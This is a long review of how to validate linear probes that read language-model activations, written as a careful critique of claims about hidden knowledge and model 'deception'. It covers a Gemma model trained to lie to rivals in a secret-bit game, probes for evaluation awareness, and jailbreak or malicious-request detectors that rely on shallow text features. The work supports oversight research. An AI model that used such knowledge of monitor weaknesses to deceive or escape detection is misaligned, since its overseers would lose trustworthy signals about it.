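| Probe uncertain | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| Probe confidently wrong | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

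The question about Sting belongs in the top left cell. "Deception" is in quotation marks because confident opposition between the probe and the output is necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and say another. "Confabulation" means that either the probe or the output is confidently wrong while the other is unsure. "Heterogeneity" means that the probe and the output do well on different questions.

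Most disagreements fell outside the "deception" cell because either the probe or the output was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, and the two rarely gave confident, opposing answers. Only CREAK produced a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many probe errors. GPT-J's outputs on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, no better than guessing, while the probe reached 71.0%. The researchers thought a better prompt would probably have changed the CREAK results considerably.

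Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, and Casper traces this to an unequal comparison, since the probe had learned from many labelled examples of the task and the model answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on similar examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

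Averaging the probe's probability with GPT-J's output probability, using weights, also improved accuracy on SciQ, to 90.5% from 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the output alone. The output therefore contained information the probe had missed, which would be surprising if the probe captured everything the model represented and the output were a distorted version of it.

Both models are far less capable than current ones, and each experiment used a single prompt template. The proportions may be quite different in a model that has learned to follow instructions or pursue goals. The sorting method applies to any model, though, and a difference in accuracy alone doesn't show which cells it came from.

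### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They defined knowledge by ranking. For a given question, take every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate answer, and score all the candidates by some method. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score, which can use its activations, gives a higher average K than any external score based on its output probabilities. The researchers tested three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked. They left out confidence that the model states in words because it performed poorly in early tests.

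One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores (the adjusted probability is omitted):

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
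| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, which the researchers call perfect knowledge. But the probe's scores, read as probabilities, imply that "Volvo Buses" is slightly more likely to be wrong than right and that "Volvo" is very likely to be wrong. K measures whether the activations help to order the candidates. It ignores the size of the scores, so it doesn't measure the gap between an internal reading and a stated value.

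The full study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions each on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the reference answer if it was missing. A larger model judged which candidates were correct. The researchers trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model.

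The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a relative gap of 40%, so the figure doesn't mean that the models hide 40% of what they know.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The practical benefit was smaller, as choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

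Ranking answers to the same question is a strength of the design, because a probe that had only learned to recognize hard questions would have no advantage. But Casper's complaint about unequal training applies here too, since the probe learned from labelled examples and none of the external scores did. The wording of the answers could also have helped the probe, because every correct answer in its training data matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from deliberately erratic sampling.

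Other evidence is less favourable to hidden knowledge. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites work by Servedio and colleagues in which a model's internal states were only weakly useful for picking the correct response from its own samples. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, a probe did about as well with another model's activations as with those of the answering model. The researchers suspect this is because models largely get the same questions right. A successful correctness probe may therefore be measuring how difficult a question is for models in general, rather than information that only one model has about itself.

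### What a gap can mean

The explanation that gets the most attention is concealment, in which a model might represent the truth but state something else because its training rewarded that. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* gives the milder example of refusal training, which can divert the output from an answer that the earlier computation supports. If concealment were the cause, the gap should grow when misleading the user would benefit the model and shrink when it wouldn't.

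Information can also fail to reach the answer without any such incentive. Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely declined the unanswerable questions that a probe could identify, may be an example. According to Oliver's Notes, later layers may not move the information into the part of the stream that determines the output, or an attention component may lower a word's score because the word has already appeared in the text. The fault may also lie in the last step. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that a small model's token scores ranked the answers to logic questions well, but the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

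Rubin and colleagues' experiment shows that the gap between a probe's reading and a model's answers can be large even when the model is concealing nothing. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, their probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at the guessing rate of 11.1%. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%, so the model had learned to report information that the probe could already read early in training. The result also depended on where the researchers altered the activations. When they did so at layer 6 instead of layer 0 (the first layer), the finished model answered only 37.7% of questions correctly. Before any training, when the network had random weights and no knowledge to conceal, the probe already reached 37.2%.

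Work on more recent models also points to faulty recall. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* used behavioural tests, not probes, on models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5. It concluded that many of the models' factual errors occur because they fail to retrieve facts they have stored.

A gap may instead arise because the question and the probe draw on different computations. Producing an answer and judging a proposed one are different tasks, and a model can be better at the second. In the Volvo example, Gemma almost never generated "Volvo Buses" but gave it a 98% chance of being correct when asked. Both results come from the model's outputs, so this difference appears without a probe. Liu and colleagues favour a similar explanation in *Cognitive Dissonance*, attributing most of the disagreements they found to different routes to a prediction rather than an intention to give a false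 answer.

Finally, the probe may be wrong. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), differences in task format entirely explained a probe's perfect score.

The size of a gap doesn't show which of these causes produced it, and several may operate at once. Oliver's Notes recommends intervening on the model to tell them apart. For example, if a component is suppressing the correct answer, disabling that component should make the answer more likely.

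## How can one check that a probe reads the model's state?

Before asking why a model's words differ from a probe's reading, researchers need to know that the reading is right. They can compare the probe with a baseline that should do worse, test it on cases where a shortcut would fail, or alter the activations and see how the model responds.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself and use the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get this way. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe sorts each word of a sentence into one of 45 grammatical categories. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo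 can't have learned these arbitrary pairings, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its category. They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
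| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large perceptron could memorize almost any assignment of categories to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking it to 10 units made memorization harder and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help, though it was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

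Low selectivity counts against a probe, but there is no natural cutoff, and the result depends on how hard the control task is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure, because memorizing one label per word was easier than reading labels that depend on context. For another group of tasks, the control test contained only word sequences that the probe had never seen, so memorization didn't help, the control score fell below zero, and selectivity was higher than the score on the real task.

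A control should test for the shortcut that researchers suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels among examples at the same position, preserving each position's success rate. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

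Shuffling all the labels at random is a weaker test. When *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models on a three-class task, average accuracy fell to 33.2%, which is chance. That rules out a bug that would produce high accuracy with any labels. But a classifier that only counted words would also have fallen to chance, so the test can't show that a probe reads anything beyond the words.

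### Text-only baselines

To test for that, researchers train a simple classifier on the text alone, using the same labels and the same training and test examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats the stronger of two baselines, and reports the difference in percentage points. One baseline always guesses the most common class, and the other is a text classifier that weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are.

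Many successful probes do little or no better than a text-only baseline. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on examples from the datasets they were trained on, but a classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports similar results for toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), where word patterns alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. On sentiment, however, a method using activations beat the text baseline by 13 points.

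Other probes have clearly outperformed text-only baselines. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe detected high-stakes conversations significantly better than word statistics did. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested whether Wang and colleagues' criticism applied to its own probe, which reads a safety classifier's activations to find unsafe items that the classifier has missed. The probe caught 29.1% to 80.6% of these items, depending on the classifier and dataset. A text-only version caught 6.6% to 55.8%, and trailed the probe by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

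In the small LessWrong experiment described earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B read records of login sessions. The probe was 88.6% accurate, against 76.9% from the transcript alone. Each session was in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" and "locked", and three failed attempts locked the account. In some sessions, the state depended on the order of events as well as their counts. On those sessions, the probe scored 80.8%, while a classifier using only word counts scored 53% and no method that ignored order could have exceeded 60.4%.

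The activations therefore carried information about order. But a short program that applied the login rules to the transcript would have been right every time, so the text already contained that information. The probe's lead shows only that the model had partly interpreted the text. When the property is confidence, the model's own output probabilities are another baseline.

### An untrained network as a baseline

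Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, so a probe may recover a good deal of information from them. If the probe does about as well there as on the trained network, its accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the signal.

Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomized the layers that combine words into a sentence. A linear probe on the random layers was 96.3% accurate at part-of-speech tagging, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random ones, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognizing individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the trained layer had learned almost nothing about grammar.

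The figure of 20.6 is also a reason to be cautious about selectivity. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but layers with random weights scored fairly well.

In the login study, the probe did much worse on an untrained network, but a control task with meaningless labels based on the transcript's phrasing showed that probes on early layers were partly memorizing templates. The researcher therefore used layer 18, although layer 4 had given the highest accuracy.

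### New topics and templates

If training and test examples come from the same source, a probe can pass the test by learning features of that source. Researchers can check for this by holding out a whole topic, dataset or prompt template from training. A sharp fall in accuracy on the held-out examples counts against the probe.

Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose for Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite user messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, and by adding conversational prompts from a test dataset. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. The table gives the share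 of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognize the format of a benchmark. The second did much better, but it was evaluated on examples from the same four sources as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognize the sources. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both datasets consist of safety tests. The model may not have recognized them as tests either.

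Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one collection of malicious requests and one of harmless instructions, then tested it on two malicious collections not used in training. The probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of the requests. To find out what the probes had learned, they had GPT-4o make malicious requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions from two of the collections, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, so the probes had been relying largely on the form of the sentence.

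Held-out data helps only if it includes cases where the intended property and its likely substitutes differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one.

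With a rival, the true bit and the expected answer are opposites. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. Someone who assumed it was a truth probe might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly, although it may only have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 for truth on the same rival conversations.

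### Changing the activations

A common way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is ablation, in which researchers remove the part of the activation vector **h** that lies along the probe's weights. If **ŵ** is the weight vector scaled to a length of 1, the new vector is

**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **ŵ**)**ŵ**

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that ablating the part of the activations a probe reads doesn't show whether the model uses the property, because the information may survive elsewhere. Researchers often take a large drop in performance after ablation as evidence that the model uses the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the activations contain the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y). The model's performance collapses if it also reads the first copy, and stays the same if it reads the second.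 In both cases, a new probe can still recover y. Jiang tested this on small models that tracked properties such as bracket depth, and new probes almost always regained the original accuracy.

Jiang keeps removing probe directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after full removal, but under 3% after random removal. One pretrained model had lost only 0.02% when Jiang removed a single direction, but lost almost all of its accuracy after full removal. The method only ensures that linear probes can't recover the property, so a model might still represent it in another form.

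Some parts of what a probe reads may affect the model's output more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

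Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The difference was smaller on held-out statements, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing the probe-only ones changed 8.5%. The intervention didn't make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

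If an intervention has no effect, the method itself may have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked for this by intervening at the position where the model gives its answer, where an effect should have been obvious. None of the 400 answers changed, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

A probe's weights may also be the wrong direction to push the model in, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Suppose one activation contains the property plus background noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the property changes only the first activation, so adding it means moving along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's weights would also change the second activation. In a study of medical errors, *Decodable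 but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence in individual cases and the effect of pushing the activations (r = −0.002).

### Syntax probes and grammar tests

If probe accuracy reflects how well models handle grammar, models with higher probe accuracy should do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which others. They also tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

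None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP scores. The best explained about 5% of the variation between models, after adjustment for the small sample. Only two of the probes significantly predicted scores in any of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, and both did so only for the agreement of words such as "himself" with the words they refer to. The researchers suspect that this was a coincidence. A control probe, which predicted similarities in word meaning and had nothing to do with syntax, predicted scores on irregular word forms.

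They also looked at single sentences from four difficult sets of items. Some of these required a verb to agree with its subject, so they checked whether the probe had correctly linked the two words. In three of the sets, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time.

The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't show that models ignore the structure the probes recovered. Thirty-two models are also too few to rule out a modest relationship. The results do show that a good probe score can't replace a test of behaviour. The same applies to safety probes, since a detector can be nearly perfect at its own task and still fail to predict which answers are wrong.

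### The split-half check

When a probe gives the wrong answer, the model may represent something false, or the probe may be guessing. The split-half check helps distinguish these cases. Researchers split the training data into two non-overlapping parts, train a new probe on each, and compare the two on the cases the original probe got wrong. If the activations contain a definite but false value, both new probes should tend to output it. If they often disagree, the original errors probably came from the probe.

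The login study used this check because its probe often confused "two failures" with "locked", which differ only in the number of failed attempts. When the researcher restricted the choice to those two states in sessions where order mattered, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Yet the original probe had given its wrong answers with 79% to 93% confidence. The two new probes agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors. The researcher concluded that the probe was guessing because it had no clear count to read, rather than reading a faulty count that the model had kept.

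In the same study, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it usually chose "locked". The researcher described the model as growing more certain that the account was locked. The split-half result suggests a simpler explanation. Because a locked account stays locked, the probe may have learned that long uneventful stretches usually follow a lockout.

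If two probes trained on different halves of the data disagree, that is good evidence against treating a reading as the model's belief, although they will disagree somewhat more just because training on half the data makes them less accurate. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reading is the model's belief, because both probes can learn the same shortcut. For example, two probes trained on different benchmark questions would probably both misclassify a reformatted user message as a test.

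For a gap, researchers should run the check on the cases where the probe and the model's words disagree. Take the earlier example of 95% stated confidence and a probe reading of 60%. If two new probes read 58% and 63%, the gap is at least reproducible. If they read 55% and 93%, it depends mostly on which examples the probe happened to learn from, and it would be a mistake to say that the model secretly doubts its answer. (These numbers are invented.)

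### When real gaps are rare

Even a probe that passes every check can produce mostly false alarms if real gaps are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers have a real gap, and that a probe catches 94% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

real gaps flagged: 100 × 0.94 = 94

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.03 = 297

precision: 94 ÷ (94 + 297) = 24%

When 1% of answers have a real gap and the probe's false-alarm rate is 3%, about three out of four of its flags are wrong. On a test set in which half the answers had a gap, its precision would be 97%, so results from balanced datasets can overstate a probe's precision in use. To reach 50% precision when 1% of answers have a gap, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.95%.

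The same problem affects estimates of how common gaps are. The probe flags 391 answers, or 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. Researchers who know its error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.0391 − 0.03) ÷ (0.94 − 0.03) = 1%

But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 3.9% instead of 3%, the same 391 flags would be consistent with almost no real gaps.

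## How much of the gap is already visible in the model's output probabilities?

A model's written answer leaves out most of what its token scores contain. If the scores are 5.1 for "YES" and 5.0 for "NO" and the program picks the higher one, the reader sees the same "YES" as if the scores had been 9 and 1. A probe that detects how close the scores were has found information that is missing from the text but already present in the token scores.

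The simplest way to use these scores is the output margin, the difference between the scores for two candidate answers:

m = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

The margin m is 0.1 in the first case and 8 in the second. The model's probability for "YES" is e^m times its probability for "NO". Calculating the margin requires no probe or labelled examples. If the margin separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a probe does, the probe adds nothing to what the output already shows.

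### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues compared the two on 600 short logical arguments, built from 30 patterns of deduction on 20 topics each. They paired every valid conclusion with an invalid one, which reversed the conclusion's meaning in 527 cases, for instance by adding "not", and swapped names or phrases in the rest. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, read the premises and one conclusion, then had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed.

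The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations, trained on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested on the remaining one in rotation, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. On the same test, a baseline that measured only word overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759. The probe still reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones, apart from a few changes in word endings.

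Some of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion swapped two roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". On those items, the score was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

The output margin scored 0.887. The model gave "YES" a higher score than "NO" on every question, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Most of the information that seemed hidden in the activations had therefore reached the model's output scores, and was lost only when the program turned those scores into a word.

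### From activations to margin to answer

The model calculates the margin from its final activation vector **h** and nothing else:

m = **u** · **h**

Here **u** is the difference between the unembedding weights for "YES" and those for "NO". If the program must choose one of the two words, its choice depends only on whether m is above zero. The sequence is

activations → margin → answer

The activations determine the margin, and the margin determines the answer, but neither step can be reversed. The best possible prediction from the activations is therefore at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the answer. Villuri and colleagues take this principle from Blackwell's (1953) work on comparing experiments.

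The principle applies to ideal predictors, so a real probe can do worse than the margin if it has too little training data or reads an unsuitable layer. The sequence also assumes a forced choice between two words, but a model that writes freely may produce neither.

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's answers carry no information:

| Regime | Output margin | Probe | What would help |
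|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

"Concealed" means that the activations contain the verdict but the direction **u** does not capture it. The term implies no intention to hide anything. "Absent" means only that no linear probe found the verdict at any layer. The regimes can overlap. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, but a smaller concealed part accounts for the probe's 0.076 lead over the margin.

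### Moving the threshold

In an invented example, three valid conclusions have margins of 6, 5 and 4.5, and three invalid ones have margins of 4.7, 3 and 2. All six are above zero, so the model always answers "YES" and gets three right. But the margins separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, and if "YES" required a margin above 4, five of the six answers would be right.

Qwen3-0.6B's margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, again in rotation, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so an answer counted as "YES" only if the model gave "YES" at least 95% of the probability shared by the two words. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the new threshold closed 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers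 and the probe.

The researchers got the same 81.0% without fitting anything to labels, by placing the threshold at the median margin. This requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. The threshold also depends on the wording of the question. When they reused the threshold on another phrasing, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

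Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell to almost exactly the cutoff and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write out its reasoning for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, without access to the activations. However, the model probably computed some of those answers only while writing.

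Training a model to please users does not seem to explain its tendency to answer "YES". The version of Qwen3-0.6B without that training already had margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero and answered "YES" almost every time.

A threshold can't fix failures that reverse the ranking. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The information was still present, but the model had attached the letters to the wrong verdicts.

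### Larger models

The probe's advantage shrank quickly as the models grew:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
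| Probe's advantage in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

(The advantages come from unrounded scores.) The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Most of the large gap between the probe and the written answers at 8B came from this failure to follow the answer format, but someone who compared only those two might have taken it for hidden knowledge.

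The probe's remaining advantage at 4B and 8B is barely distinguishable from zero, even though only the probe learned from labelled examples. At 4B, the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the 82 questions that the model got wrong (63.4%). But its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies 60 errors on the 1,200 questions, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right. The net gain was 22 questions.

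### Mazes and freely written answers

In a second task, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a claim about its final position is true. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the claim alone did not indicate whether it was true. A probe given only the claim scored exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The researchers classed this as absence because they think the model can't track such long paths without writing them down. This is a useful check on the method, since a probe that found a strong signal here would probably have been computing the endpoint itself.

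On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a miniature version of the logic result, but here the margin captured less than half of the probe's lead over guessing, compared with over 80% in the logic test. A user with only the output scores would therefore have missed most of what the probe could read.

The researchers also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most studies of hidden knowledge work. Two larger models judged whether each conclusion was correct. For the 4B model, under a strict standard of correctness, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness, scored 0.947, while a probe scored 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot without a probe.

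This result did not show up with a simpler labeling method, which counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the right keywords. With those labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the ten features 0.870. The keyword method judged 15.7% of the answers correct, while the larger models accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them by reading the wording from the activations.

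All these tests used synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't intervene on the activations. A misplaced threshold also can't explain every gap that other studies have reported. Gekhman and colleagues measured their average gap of 40% by ranking answers to the same question, and shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

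### Output confidence inside a probe's score

The model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so a probe can score well by estimating those probabilities. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that the probability a model assigns to a sentence could be estimated from its activations with moderate accuracy. Adding the actual probability to a probe for grammaticality made little difference, which suggests that the probe already captured most of the useful information in that probability.

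Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's score this overlap accounts for. The probe read the activations at each token of Wikipedia text and predicted the model's loss there, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Output confidence was the highest probability the model gave to any token. Carmichael then calculated the partial correlation between probe and loss, which is the correlation that remains after removing what confidence can explain. With one control, the formula is

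r(probe, loss | confidence) = (r_pl − r_pc × r_lc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_lc²))

where p, l and c stand for probe, loss and confidence. For example, suppose that the probe and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and that each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. More than half of the apparent signal has gone.

For the smallest version of GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 once Carmichael controlled for confidence and the length of the activation vector. Confidence accounted for the whole drop. This was the smallest proportional drop among the 14 models. The average drop was 60.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, at 75.8%.

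Even these figures may overstate what the activations add, because the highest probability is only one feature of the output. When Carmichael also controlled for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, GPT-2's correlation fell further, to 0.211. Qwen 2.5 7B's correlation fell from 0.650 without controls to 0.240 with the standard controls, and to 0.103 when entropy was added. Qwen's correlation was therefore higher than GPT-2's without controls, but about half as large with all of them.

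Some models had almost no signal beyond output confidence. In the Pythia family, whose models were trained on the same data with the same general method, the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models had partial correlations of about 0.11. Both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. Six other Pythia sizes ranged from 0.21 to 0.38, including the 1-billion-parameter model, which is between the two weak ones in size. In Llama, the partial correlation fell from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion. Using larger probes or probing other layers did not restore the signal.

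Carmichael attributes the pattern in Pythia to architecture, but only two designs show the collapse, and no other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the study can't show which of these matters. Training clearly matters too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector width, yet scored 0.313 and 0.093. The signal also fluctuated during the training of Pythia 1.4B, which scored 0.314 early on, then 0.113, then 0.214, and 0.106 at the end. The third score would have put it among the models that keep the signal.

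The practical benefit was small even where the signal survived. Carmichael had the probe and output confidence each flag 20% of tokens, then counted the errors that only the probe caught. On GPT-2 these were 14.9% of all errors, but flagging tokens at random would have caught 13.0%, because any second monitor will catch some of the errors the first one missed. With 10% of tokens flagged, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%. The paper's main practical claim is that the probe catches about one in eight confident errors on question-answering tasks, but Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for those tasks.

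The probe also failed on fluent, confident falsehoods, where a second check would be most useful. Its AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.568 for three models on such answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Carmichael's probe learned to predict token-level loss on Wikipedia text, so a probe trained directly on false answers might still detect them.

### Reporting what the probe adds

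Villuri and colleagues recommend that probing studies report the output margin, corrected for any misplaced threshold, alongside the probe's score. A claim about hidden information should then rest on the difference between the two. Like text-only baselines, the output baseline should be trained on the same examples as the probe. Researchers should also report how much adding the probe improves a predictor, with a margin of uncertainty.

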